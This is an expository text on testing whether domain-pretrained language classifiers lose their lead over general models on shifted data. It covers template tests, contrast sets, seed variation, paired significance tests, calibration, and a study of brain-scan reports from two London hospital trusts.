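A template is a sentence with slots. To test one ability, the evaluator writes templates that require it, lists words for each slot and assigns the correct label. A program then generates every combination, and the failure rate for each template is the share of its cases where the model predicts the wrong label. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this approach from software testing in a method called CheckList. In their trial with 18 practitioners, those given a list of abilities and the template tool found about six notable faults in a model in two hours, while those given neither found about two.

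Other researchers have built tests from templates. The HANS challenge set uses sentence pairs with overlapping words to target a known shortcut, and the DECK tests are for models that detect depression.

A model may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to label film-review excerpts as positive or negative, then tested them on neutral sentences containing a negation, such as "This aircraft is not private". BERT failed 98.4% of these cases and RoBERTa failed 95.4%. But neither model was fine-tuned on neutral examples, and they also failed 94.6% and 81.8% of neutral sentences without a negation. The evaluator should always include a control like this, which removes only the suspected difficulty.

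Another, more informative template of theirs produces sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". BERT failed 84.8% of these cases and RoBERTa 7.2%, although their accuracies on real review excerpts containing a negation were similar, at 91.5% and 93.9%.

As an original example, suppose a clinic wants a model to flag messages reporting that someone took, or may have taken, too much medicine. The suspicion is that the model reacts to the words "double dose" whatever the rest of the message says. The template is:

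{PERSON} {STATUS} a double dose of {DRUG} this morning.

| Filled example | Expected label | Answer based on "double dose" alone |
|---|---|---|
| My father took a double dose of warfarin this morning. | Flag | Flag |
| My father may have taken a double dose of warfarin this morning. | Flag | Flag |
| My father nearly took a double dose of warfarin this morning. | Do not flag | Flag |
| My father did not take a double dose of warfarin this morning. | Do not flag | Flag |

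Only the status changes within each group of four sentences, and a model passes the group if it gets all four right. A model that relies on the word "not" would fail only the third sentence, so the pattern of errors helps identify the shortcut. Clinicians should approve the labels, particularly for "may have taken". The evaluator should also write several templates with different wording, because a model may fail one and pass another.

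### The adverse-drug-event templates

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates*, MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues (2024) compared how well a domain model and a general model recognise social media posts that report an adverse drug event (a harmful effect of a medicine). The domain model, BioRedditBERT, is BioBERT further pretrained on 800,000 health-related Reddit posts. The general model, XLM-RoBERTa, is a multilingual encoder without specific medical pretraining. They fine-tuned both on 28,468 posts, of which 8.75% reported an event.

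On the held-out test set, BioRedditBERT had an F1 of 0.698 for posts reporting an event, and XLM-RoBERTa had 0.700. MacPhail and colleagues then tested the models on 11,265 filled templates. The table gives each model's recall for the correct label, the share of cases it got right.

| Test | Correct label | BioRedditBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out posts | Event | 68% | 68% |
| Held-out posts | No event | 97.5% | 97.5% |
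| Harm follows the drug, in standard wording ("before", "after") | Event | 48% | 25% |
| Harm follows the drug, with one time expression ("3 months ago") | Event | 90% | 80% |
| Harm reported in a positive tone | Event | 72% | 68% |
| Sentence has a negation, but the harm did occur | Event | 60% | 41% |
| Writer denies the harm | No event | 92% | 94% |
| Side effect is welcome to the writer | No event | 7.5% | 5.8% |

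The two models are practically tied on held-out posts, with the general model, XLM-RoBERTa, nominally ahead of the domain model, BioRedditBERT, by 0.002. On the templates, the domain model leads by 23 points when the harm follows the drug in standard wording and by 19 on negations that don't concern the harm. The nominal ranking on these two tests therefore changes in the domain model's favour, the opposite of the reversal that a buyer of a domain model would worry about. The general model leads by 2 points on denied harms. Results are mixed across three wordings that put the harm before the drug. BioRedditBERT's recall ranges from 54% to 78% and XLM-RoBERTa's from 62% to 74%, so the general model leads by at least 8 points on one wording and the domain model by at least 4 on another. MacPhail and colleagues report no repeated seeds, so the small held-out difference isn't reliable evidence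 of which model was ahead to begin with.

The larger differences also rest on far fewer templates than test cases. Each negation template was combined with 15 harms and 5 drug names, so only four templates produced the 300 cases behind the 19-point lead. Scores varied between templates, and four others could have given a different lead. The 23-point lead on time order comes from 12 templates, but their labels are open to dispute. The annotation rules for the posts required the writer to connect the harm with the drug, whereas a template such as "Before having acid reflux, I was put on zoloft" states only which came first, so a model could reasonably answer "no event".

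The fine-tuning data may explain part of the negation result. That data included 246 posts from *NADE* (2021), in which annotators had rewritten real tweets to deny the event. All 246 are labeled "no event", so both models could have learned to treat a negation word as evidence that nothing happened. That would fit their high scores when the writer denies the harm and their much lower scores when the negation concerns something else.

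The clearest weakness affects both models. They labelled 96% of the sentences about potentially welcome side effects as adverse events, including sentences in which the writer was happy to have lost weight. Switching from one model to the other would not help a drug-safety team with this problem.

### Small edits that change the label

A contrast set consists of a real test example and one or more slightly edited versions, usually with a different correct label. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that the experts who built a dataset also write the edits. They first list the abilities the task requires, then draw examples from the test set and change each as little as possible. They should not look at a model's answers while editing, because that would tailor the test to one model's faults. A model's consistency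 is the share of contrast sets in which it labels every version correctly, including the original.

Gardner and colleagues edited 488 IMDb film reviews to turn praise into criticism or the reverse. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones, and its consistency, the share of pairs in which it classified both versions correctly, was 77.8%. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edited reviews were about as easy for people to classify. BERT also seems to have rarely misclassified both versions of a review, because its two error rates (6.2% and 15.8%) add up to almost exactly the share of pairs with at least one error (22.2%). In most of those pairs, BERT probably gave both versions the same label, as it would if it relied on the words they shared.

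Most edits took one to three minutes, which comes to between 17 and 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Some medical texts are harder to edit. In *Increasing Adverse Drug Events extraction robustness on social media*, Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues (2022) asked four volunteers to edit 260 tweets to deny an adverse event or only speculate about one. For example, "#restlesslegs #quetiapine" became "no #restlesslegs for me on #quetiapine". The volunteers reviewed one another's versions and discarded any they could not agree were clear and natural, which left 251 denials and 227 speculations.

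Failing a contrast set shows that the model does not respond correctly to a difference that decides the label in that text. Passing is weaker evidence, because nobody can write every possible small edit. Consistency also doesn't predict accuracy in use, where documents rarely arrive in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels.

### Typing errors and other edits that keep the label

To test for typing noise, a program swaps two neighbouring characters in each text, so that "thanks" becomes "thakns". The evaluator runs the model on both versions and counts a failure if its answer changes. Ribeiro and colleagues also required the predicted probability to move by more than 0.1, so that tiny changes near the threshold did not count. The test needs no labels, so it takes little effort to run on documents from the setting where the model will be used. In medical text, the program should leave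 numbers alone, because a swap can turn 15 mg into 51 mg.

One character swap per text caused failures in 5.2% of airline tweets for BERT and 3.8% for RoBERTa. The rates were 18.2% and 12.0% when the task was to decide whether two questions had the same meaning. BERT and RoBERTa are general models, so these results don't show whether domain pretraining helps. A domain model with its own vocabulary might be more sensitive to typos in technical terms. It normally reads a drug name as one token, and a typo splits the name into pieces, while a general model reads it in pieces either way. An evaluator could test this hypothesis by measuring failures separately for typos in technical terms and typos in ordinary words.

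A low failure rate on a typo test can be misleading, because a model that gives every text the same answer never fails. The evaluator should therefore also report accuracy on a labelled sample, with and without the typos. Random letter swaps also differ from the mistakes people make, such as spelling a drug name by its sound, so the test does not predict how often the model will fail on real messages.

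For some edits, it isn't obvious whether the answer should stay the same. In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) changed only the patient's age, gender or ethnicity in 9,829 hospital admission notes. They measured how this changed three domain models' predictions of diagnoses and death in hospital, without scoring the predictions as right or wrong. BioBERT's predicted risk of death hardly changed with age until patients were over 90. Age is a real risk factor, but an ordinary invariance test would count this insensitivity as robustness. PubMedBERT, the biomedical model that Gu and colleagues pretrained from scratch, had the best held-out scores by a small margin, but it lowered its probability for many diagnoses when a note described the patient as transgender. Only seven patients in the training data were described as transgender.

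### The objection that templates are artificial

Critics of constructed tests object that the sentences are unnatural and the mix of tests is arbitrary. MacPhail and colleagues acknowledge that their templates produce phrases such as "After taking cymbalta, I had weight gain", and that in one test, every template about an unwelcome side effect contains the word "problem", which a model could use as a cue. *AutoTestForge* (2025), a paper on automated testing, notes that developers or domain experts typically rely on their experience to choose which abilities to test.

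The mix can decide which model wins. In the two negation tests, 300 cases report an event and 825 don't. Changing only this proportion, and keeping each model's recall as it is, gives these overall pass rates:

| Share of negation cases that report an event | BioRedditBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 8.75%, as in the fine-tuning data | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| 26.7%, as in the templates | 83.5% | 79.9% |
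| 50% | 76.0% | 67.5% |

Template tests are useful for diagnosing the causes of errors, but they don't estimate performance in use. Ribeiro and colleagues present CheckList as a complement to ordinary test sets, not a replacement. Averaging the template results into a single score is a poor way to choose a model, because the average depends on the mix of tests. Developers can still use the recall on each test, which doesn't depend on the mix, to decide what to fix. Unnatural wording remains a problem even for diagnosis, because it could affect one model more than another.

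A diagnosed weakness matters more when the inputs that trigger it are common. MacPhail and colleagues had annotators check 1,000 real tweets, and the annotators found eight with expressions of time order and only one with a negation. At that rate, even a 19-point difference on negations would change overall accuracy by about 0.02 points. The same difference would matter far more in hospital notes, where clinicians routinely record the symptoms a patient doesn't have.

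*SYNTHEVAL* (2024) offers a less arbitrary way to choose tests. Its method starts with generated sentences, looks for phrases that a model repeatedly gets wrong, and only then turns them into templates. A sentiment model with over 92% accuracy on standard benchmarks misread sentences containing "was blown away". An evaluator comparing two models should search for failures in both, just as when choosing shifted test sets.

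Once a template has revealed a weakness, the evaluator can look for the same construction in real documents. Scaboro and colleagues did this for negation and speculation by searching tweets for a list of cue words. They checked about 4,000 matches by hand and built their test set only from those that all four annotators agreed on. Scores on such a set show whether the weakness also affects naturally written text, and the number of matches helps estimate how often it will matter.

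## Comparing two models and establishing a reversal

To establish a reversal, an evaluator fine-tunes the domain model and the general model under the same conditions, scores both on the held-out and shifted test sets, and checks that the change in their ranking is unlikely to be due to chance. Unequal tuning, a difference in model size or one unlucky training run can each change the ranking for reasons unrelated to domain pretraining.

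### Matching the two models

In a matched comparison, the models have the same architecture, size and vocabulary, and the evaluator fine-tunes them on the same examples, so they differ only in their pretraining text. BERT and BioBERT are close to matched because BioBERT started from BERT's weights and kept its vocabulary, but BioBERT has had more training. A stricter control would continue BERT's pretraining for the same number of steps on general text, or on text from an unrelated field, as Gururangan and colleagues did with product reviews.

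Both models should also get the same number of tuning trials, though not necessarily the same settings, since a learning rate that suits one model may be poor for the other. More trials produce a higher best score even when the models are equally good. If scores under different settings vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 trials will beat the best of 5 by about 0.7 points on average. Some published gains are smaller than that, such as LEGAL-BERT's 0.2 points in labelling EU laws.

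The evaluator should choose each model's settings and checkpoint (saved version) using data from the original source, as in GLUE-X. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) also tuned their models this way in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*. Choosing by scores on the shifted test set would favour whichever model varies more between trials, because its best trial would lie further above its average.

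When the models also differ in size, age or vocabulary, the comparison can't show that domain pretraining caused the result:

- **Size:** Calderon and colleagues found that larger fine-tuned models scored higher and usually lost less when the domain changed, especially in classification. If a large general model overtakes a small domain model on shifted data, size alone could explain it.
- **Age:** A newer model's pretraining text may contain names and events that the older model's text lacks, which is an advantage on later documents. Its developers may also have used a better training method.
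- **Vocabulary:** A domain model pretrained from scratch normally has its own vocabulary, so its score reflects the vocabulary and the text together. Adding a third model, continued from the general one on the same domain text, helps to separate the two.

A hospital can still use an unmatched comparison to find out which of two available models works better on its documents. BioRedditBERT and XLM-RoBERTa are an unmatched pair, as are ConfliBERT and Confli-mBERT, two political violence classifiers in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026).

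### Variation between training runs

Fine-tuning involves random choices, so a different seed gives a different model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

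McCoy and colleagues tested every copy on held-out MNLI data and on HANS, the challenge set for models that rely on overlapping words. Such a model accepts that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The HANS rows below cover only pairs where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer, and guessing would score 50%.

| Accuracy of 100 copies (%) | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
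|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | below 0.5 |
| HANS, overlapping words, all five constructions | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Extra phrase after the subject ("the judge behind the manager") | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Passive sentences | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The held-out scores lie within 1.2 points of each other, while scores on overlapping words span 50 points. With a standard deviation of 12 points, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 17 points about a third of the time. A study that fine-tunes each model once could therefore find a stable lead on held-out data and a large gap on shifted data, with the sign of that gap determined largely by chance. Averaging over five runs per model reduces the standard error of the gap from 17 points to 7.6, and ten runs reduce it to 5.4.

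HANS is an extreme case, and even there the copies agreed closely on some constructions, such as passive sentences. Ordinary shifts between hospitals or websites probably cause less variation, but evaluators should measure it on their own test sets. Held-out scores can vary too. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 (a standard deviation of 3.6 points) over five seeds on COPA, a cause-and-effect task. On a task that compares pairs of questions, the standard deviation was under 0.3 points.

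Pretraining also depends on a random seed, and most developers release only one checkpoint. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish claims about one checkpoint from claims about the procedure that produced it. A researcher who says that medical pretraining makes models fragile is making a claim about the procedure and needs several pretraining runs to support it, whereas a buyer comparing two downloadable models needs only claims about those checkpoints.

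Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 copies of BERT, then continued pretraining each copy on text with swapped gender pronouns. They measured how strongly each model's handling of pronouns correlated with the real gender balance of occupations. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 among the original copies, so if they had compared one altered copy with an unrelated original, the result would have depended heavily on which copies they chose. Instead, they compared each altered copy with the original it came from and found a reliable average fall of 0.162. Researchers can use the same design for domain models made by continued pretraining.

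A more recent experiment suggests that the pretraining seed can matter more than the fine-tuning seed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on artificial statements about the positions of cities. They fine-tuned each model on a new geometric task using cities from the same region, then tested it on questions that mixed regions. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference. The artificial task may exaggerate the effect, since the models had to infer a map from character strings. But if something similar happens in BERT-type models, fine-tuning one checkpoint repeatedly will miss part of the uncertainty about a pretraining method.

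### Source drop and target drop

Calderon and colleagues argue that a drop can have two reference points. Let SS be a model's score when its training and test data both come from the source domain. ST is its score when it is trained on the source domain and tested on the target domain, and TT is its score when both come from the target domain. Then:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

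The source drop is the usual drop in score from a held-out test set to a shifted one. The last term, SS − TT, measures how much harder the target domain is for a model with suitable training data. In Calderon and colleagues' example, a model fine-tuned on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C.

| Test domain | Score after training on A | Score after training on the test domain | Source drop | Target drop |
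|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |

The source drops are identical, but on C the model does better than one trained on C. C is harder, so someone who saw only the fall from 90 to 75 would wrongly attribute it to the shift.

Calderon and colleagues tested more than 14,000 domain shifts across seven tasks, with equal amounts of labelled data in each domain of a task. In most tasks, over half of the shifts for fine-tuned models produced both a source drop and a target drop, so the shift itself often hurts performance. But the difference in difficulty between domains accounted for at least 75% of the variation in source drops in five of the seven tasks. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because both quantities are calculated using SS.

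A smaller drop does not make a model better. Calderon and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with GPT-4, which received four worked examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning. These are averages over three domains per task:

| Task | Fine-tuned, same domain | Fine-tuned, other domains | GPT-4, same domain | GPT-4, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing titles for product reviews | 65.1 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 57.9 |
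| Judging the sentiment of reviews | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Finding which features a review praises or criticises | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |

GPT-4 has the smaller drop on all three tasks, but the fine-tuned model is still 5.3 points better at writing titles for unfamiliar products. On sentiment, the fine-tuned model goes from 0.3 points ahead of GPT-4 to 3.0 points behind. With 600 test examples, a 0.3-point lead is too small to establish which model was better on in-distribution data.

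Measuring the target drop for both candidates can narrow down the cause of a reversal. Suppose a domain model scores 85 on held-out data and 70 on shifted data, while a general model scores 82 and 75. The evaluator then fine-tunes both on an equally large set of labelled texts from the new source and tests them again on the shifted data. If they now score 76 and 81, each has a target drop of 6, and the general model suits the new texts better even with suitable training. If they score 83 and 80, the target drops are 13 and 5. The domain model can then handle the new texts, but its training on the old data transferred less well, so labelling more of the new texts may help more than switching models.

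### Testing whether the sign really changed

Suppose the held-out set for these two models has 1,000 items and the shifted set has 500. Each item falls into one of four groups.

| | Held-out items | Shifted items |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 780 | 315 |
| Only the domain model right (b) | 70 | 35 |
| Only the general model right (c) | 40 | 60 |
| Both models wrong | 110 | 90 |
| Gap in accuracy, (b − c) / n | +3.0 points | −5.0 points |

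Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each item. That difference is +1 if only the domain model is right, −1 if only the general model is right, and 0 otherwise. For n items, this gives:

variance = (b + c − (b − c)² / n) / (n − 1)

standard error = √(variance / n)

On the held-out set, the variance is (110 − 0.9) / 999 = 0.109 and the standard error is 1.05 points. The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.0 to 5.0 points. On the shifted set, the variance is (95 − 1.25) / 499 = 0.188, the standard error is 1.94 points, and the interval is about −8.8 to −1.2 points. Neither interval includes zero.

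Pairing the answers removes the variation that comes from items both models find easy or hard. An evaluator who had only the two held-out accuracies, 85% and 82%, would have to treat them as independent, which gives a standard error of 1.66 points. The interval would then run from about −0.3 to 6.3 points, leaving the held-out lead in doubt.

McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard test for comparing classifiers on the same items, uses only the disagreements:

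χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The held-out result is 30² / 110 = 8.18 (p = 0.004) and the shifted result is 25² / 95 = 6.58 (p = 0.010). Both exceed 3.84, the cut-off for significance at the 5% level. Some researchers subtract 1 from the absolute difference between b and c before squaring it, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does. This correction lowers the results to 7.65 and 6.06 but changes neither conclusion.

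The formula is unreliable when the models rarely disagree. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses the mid-p version of the test instead when there are fewer than 20 disagreements. This version starts from the exact binomial probability but counts only half the probability of the observed split. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the mid-p test performs well, and they recommend it over the exact test, which is too cautious. If 12 disagreements favour one model and 4 favour the other, the exact test gives p = 0.077 and the mid-p test gives 0.049. With so little data, the choice of test can decide whether p falls below 0.05, so the evaluator should choose the test before seeing the result.

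The gap fell by 8.0 points, from +3.0 to −5.0. If the two test sets are independent, the standard error of the change is √(1.05² + 1.94²) = 2.20 points, and its interval is about 3.7 to 12.3. To claim a reversal, the evaluator needs a held-out interval entirely above zero and a shifted interval entirely below it. The change alone isn't enough, because the gap could also fall by 8 points from +10 to +2, with the domain model still ahead, or from −1 to −9, with the general model ahead on both sets.

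A real reversal can easily fail this double test. If the true gaps were +3 and −5, test sets of these sizes would give a significant result about 82% of the time on the held-out data, 73% on the shifted data, and only about 60% on both. So if the interval for the gap on the shifted data includes zero, the ranking there is undecided, and the result does not show that the models are equal.

Testing on many shifted sets creates the opposite problem. If two models are equally good, the general model still has a 22% chance of coming out significantly ahead on at least one of ten independent sets. Holm's procedure, available in the software library *evalci* (2026), corrects for this. It compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.05 / 10, the next with 0.05 / 9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

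### What the intervals leave out

These intervals cover the sampling of items but not the choice of seeds. They describe what would happen if the same two fine-tuned models read other texts of the same kind. Suppose that repeated fine-tuning changes the shifted gap with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the average gap remains −5:

| Runs per model | Approximate 95% interval for the shifted gap |
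|---|---|
| 1, ignoring seeds | −8.8 to −1.2 |
| 1 | −13.7 to +3.7 |
| 5 | −10.2 to +0.2 |
| 10 | −9.5 to −0.5 |

Here, a single run is not enough to say which recipe is better, and even five runs per model are not quite enough. The intervals for few runs should be somewhat wider, because the evaluator must estimate the variation between seeds from those same runs. Five runs on 500 items also don't give 2,500 independent results, since all five use the same texts.

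The bootstrap can account for chance variation in both seeds and test items. Sellam and colleagues propose drawing pretraining seeds and test items separately, each with replacement, then averaging the fine-tuning runs for each pretraining seed and recalculating the gap. Repeating this at least a thousand times gives a distribution of gaps, whose middle 95% is the interval. When Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of training on swapped pronouns, resampling only seeds gave p = 0.005 and resampling only test items gave p = 0.053. Resampling both gave p = 0.132, so the result that had looked strong when only seeds were resampled was no longer statistically significant. An evaluator with one pretrained checkpoint per model can resample fine-tuning seeds in the same way, but the result then applies only to those checkpoints.

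The bootstrap also works for macro-F1. McNemar's test doesn't, because macro-F1 isn't an average of right and wrong answers. The program scores both models on the same resampled items each time, which preserves the pairing.

### Several texts from one patient, author or case

The formulas above assume that the test items are independent. Ten notes about one patient are not, because a model that misreads the patient's unusual condition in one note may misread it in all ten. If the test set contains several texts from the same patient, author or case, the evaluator should resample by that unit instead of by text. With patient notes, this means drawing whole patients for each bootstrap sample and including all of their notes.

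Miller gives a formula for the same purpose. For each patient, D is the sum of the differences between the item results (+1, 0 or −1) and the overall gap. The standard error is √(ΣD²) / n, where the sum runs over patients and n is still the number of notes. In Miller's measurements on three public benchmarks, allowing for related questions made the standard errors of single-model scores 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large.

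In the worked example, widening the interval for the shifted data by a factor of only 1.32 would make it reach zero. If the 500 notes came from 100 patients and the factor were 1.5, the interval would run from −10.7 to +0.7, and the evaluator could no longer claim a reversal.

The same patients may also appear in both test sets, for example when the split is by date. The two gaps are then correlated, so the simple formula for the change in gap no longer applies. Drawing each patient once and calculating both gaps from that patient's notes solves this.

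A large number of notes can't make up for having few patients or institutions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that intervals of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors are usually far too narrow on small test sets, and advise against using them with fewer than a few hundred items. They discuss items, but the clustered formula relies on a similar approximation over patients. If all the shifted notes come from one hospital, no calculation can show how the models would compare at a third hospital.

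### How many shifted texts to label

The number of texts needed depends on the size of the gap and on how often exactly one model is right. Miller's sample-size formula, applied to right-or-wrong answers from fixed models, becomes:

n = 7.85 × (r − g²) / g²

Here, g is the gap and r is the share of items that only one model gets right. The number 7.85 corresponds to a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

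| Share that only one model gets right | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 3 points | Gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,950 | 860 | 310 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 1,740 | 620 |
| 30% | 5,880 | 2,610 | 930 |

Card and colleagues obtained a similar figure by simulation. For a 2-point gap and 10% disagreement, 2,000 items gave nearly an 80% chance of detection, while 500 items gave about 25%. Among the significant results with 500 items, the average gap was about twice the true one, because only unusually large gaps reached significance. A significant result on a small test set can also favor the wrong model. A large reversal on a few hundred texts should therefore be checked on a second test set before anyone acts on it.

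The rate at which two models disagree on held-out data is a poor basis for choosing the size of the shifted test set. In the worked example that rate is 11%, so an evaluator relying on it would plan for about 340 shifted texts to detect a 5-point gap. The rate on the shifted set is 19%, which raises the requirement to about 590. If related texts multiply the standard error by 1.5, the evaluator needs 1.5² times as many texts, or about 1,330, with the same mix of patients and notes.

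The evaluator can measure disagreement before anyone labels a text by running both models on the new texts and counting how often their answers differ. In a task with two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. To measure only the accuracy gap, annotators need to label just the texts where the models disagree, which is about 112 of 590 texts if the disagreement rate is 19%. The annotators should not know which model gave which answer. Measuring the drops, macro-F1 or calibration still requires labels on a random sample of all the texts.

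### Calibration and fixed decision thresholds

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.8 really are positive. To check this, the evaluator sorts the texts into bands by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each band with the share of positives. The expected calibration error is the average absolute difference, weighted by the number of texts in each band. Accuracy can't replace this check, because predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same when both lead to the right answer.

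The two clinics in the first worked example differed only in the share of notes that reported a drug reaction (20% and 5%).

| Share of flagged notes that report a reaction | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Domain model | 66.7% | 29.6% |
| General model | 78.9% | 44.1% |

If the domain model gave every flagged note a probability of 0.667, it would be well calibrated for those notes at the first clinic and badly overconfident at the second. When only the class frequencies have changed, the evaluator can correct this by multiplying the predicted odds by the ratio of the new odds of a reaction to the old odds, (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 0.21. The predicted odds then fall from 2 to 0.42, a probability of 0.296. If the texts or the meaning of the label have changed too, the evaluator has to recalibrate the model on labelled texts from the new clinic.

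The decision threshold, the probability above which a model flags a note, can alone cause a reversal. At both clinics, the domain model found more of the reactions than the general model but also raised more false alarms. Using a single model at two different thresholds could produce the same pattern. The change in the macro-F1 gap from +0.018 to −0.052 could therefore occur even if the two models separate the notes equally well.

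To test for this, the evaluator first compares the models at the thresholds chosen on the original validation data, since an institution would carry those over. The evaluator then compares them at new thresholds chosen on the development part of the shifted data, ideally taking into account the consequences of missed cases and false alarms. If the domain model falls behind only in the first comparison, the institution may be able to reset the model's threshold instead of replacing the model.

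## What comparisons on clinical and mental-health text have found

Published studies of clinical text give little evidence that domain models fall behind general ones on text from another hospital. In the most complete comparison, which used brain-scan reports from two London hospital trusts, a radiology model kept its lead. Other studies often lack one of the four scores needed to show a reversal, or fine-tune the models again on the second dataset. Evidence on mental-health posts is even more limited.

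A domain model keeps its lead if the gap is at least as large on the shifted data as on the in-distribution data. Its lead narrows if the gap shrinks but stays positive. A comparison is undecidable if a score is missing or the differences could easily be due to chance.

### Brain-scan reports from two London trusts

Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports*, fine-tuned eight BERT-type models to decide whether a brain MRI report described an abnormality. They fine-tuned the models on 2,179 labelled reports from King's College Hospital and held out another 545 for testing. The shifted test set had 283 reports from Guy's and St Thomas', a second London trust. The same two neuroradiologists labelled all the reports using one set of written criteria, so the definition of "abnormal" stayed the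 same.

The researchers fine-tuned each model five times on King's reports, each time holding out a different fifth to choose the checkpoint. They didn't fine-tune any model on reports from the second trust. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on abnormal reports and its accuracy on normal reports. Abnormal reports made up 40.9% of the King's test set and 54.4% of the second trust's, but this difference alone can't affect balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally.

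Two of the pairs, BioBERT with BERT and RadBERT with RoBERTa, are nearly matched. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego built this version of RadBERT by continuing RoBERTa's pretraining on 4.42 million American radiology reports.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | King's (held-out) | Guy's and St Thomas' (shifted) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.48 | 90.22 | 4.26 |
| BioBERT | 95.87 | 91.28 | 4.59 |
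| Gap, BioBERT minus BERT | +1.39 | +1.06 | |
| RoBERTa | 94.52 | 90.25 | 4.27 |
| RadBERT (San Diego) | 96.25 | 93.59 | 2.66 |
| Gap, RadBERT minus RoBERTa | +1.73 | +3.34 | |

RadBERT's lead was nominally wider at the second trust, while BioBERT's was slightly narrower. The study's four other biomedical or radiology models all scored above both BERT and RoBERTa at both trusts, and their leads over BERT were also larger at the second trust than at King's.

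The second trust's test set is small, with about 154 abnormal and 129 normal reports. Each additional error lowers balanced accuracy by 0.32 points if the report is abnormal and 0.39 if it is normal, so RadBERT's lead of 3.34 points amounts to nine or ten reports and BioBERT's lead of 1.06 points to about three. BioBERT and BERT each had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points between runs there, which gives the gap between them a standard error of about 0.8. That is too large to tell whether BioBERT was really ahead of BERT. RadBERT's lead is about four times its standard error, but that standard error accounts only for variation between runs, not for the choice of reports.

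Agarwal and colleagues also trained a classifier that used only word counts, and it overtook some of these models at the second trust. It scored 92.62 at King's, the lowest of all the trained models, but 92.30 at the second trust. BioBERT was 3.25 points ahead of it at King's and 1.02 points behind at the second trust, while RadBERT stayed ahead at both. This isn't a reversal in the sense used here, because the word-count classifier is not a general language model. It is still an easy baseline to include when auditing a model, because a language model that can't beat it at a new hospital offers little there.

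### Further pretraining on the hospitals' own reports

Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether the domain models would still outperform the others if every model was first pretrained further on local text. They continued each model's pretraining on 108,726 unlabelled reports from King's, or on 194,467 from both trusts, and then fine-tuned it on King's labels as before. They kept the labelled reports out of the pretraining text.

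| Local text used for pretraining | BioBERT minus BERT, King's | BioBERT minus BERT, second trust | RadBERT minus RoBERTa, King's | RadBERT minus RoBERTa, second trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.39 | +1.06 | +1.73 | +3.34 |
| King's only | +0.13 | −0.92 | −0.12 | +0.29 |
| Both trusts | +0.09 | −1.56 | +0.11 | +0.15 |

The leads almost disappeared after either kind of local pretraining. An analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain, showed no significant differences among the eight models. For the second trust, the p-values were 0.071 after pretraining on King's text and 0.159 after pretraining on text from both trusts.

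The BioBERT results can't establish whether its performance reversed between the two trusts. Its gap went from +0.09 at King's to −1.56 at the second trust, but the King's lead is far too small to establish that BioBERT was ahead there. The deficit at the second trust amounts to four or five reports, and it stands out partly because it is one of the largest among many possible pairs.

After this extra step, BERT is also a domain model, because it has continued pretraining on radiology reports. The result therefore suggests that earlier biomedical pretraining adds little once a model has been trained on enough of the hospital's own text. Pretraining on King's reports did help, raising the average score by 1.41 points at King's and by 3.17 points at the second trust.

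Pretraining on text from King's helped more at the other trust, partly because the models had more errors to correct there. Even as a share of the original error, the improvement was larger at the second trust, at about 38% compared with 30% at King's. Both trusts are also specialist neuroscience centres in the same city. Pretraining on one hospital's notes may transfer less well to a hospital in another country, or to one that treats different conditions.

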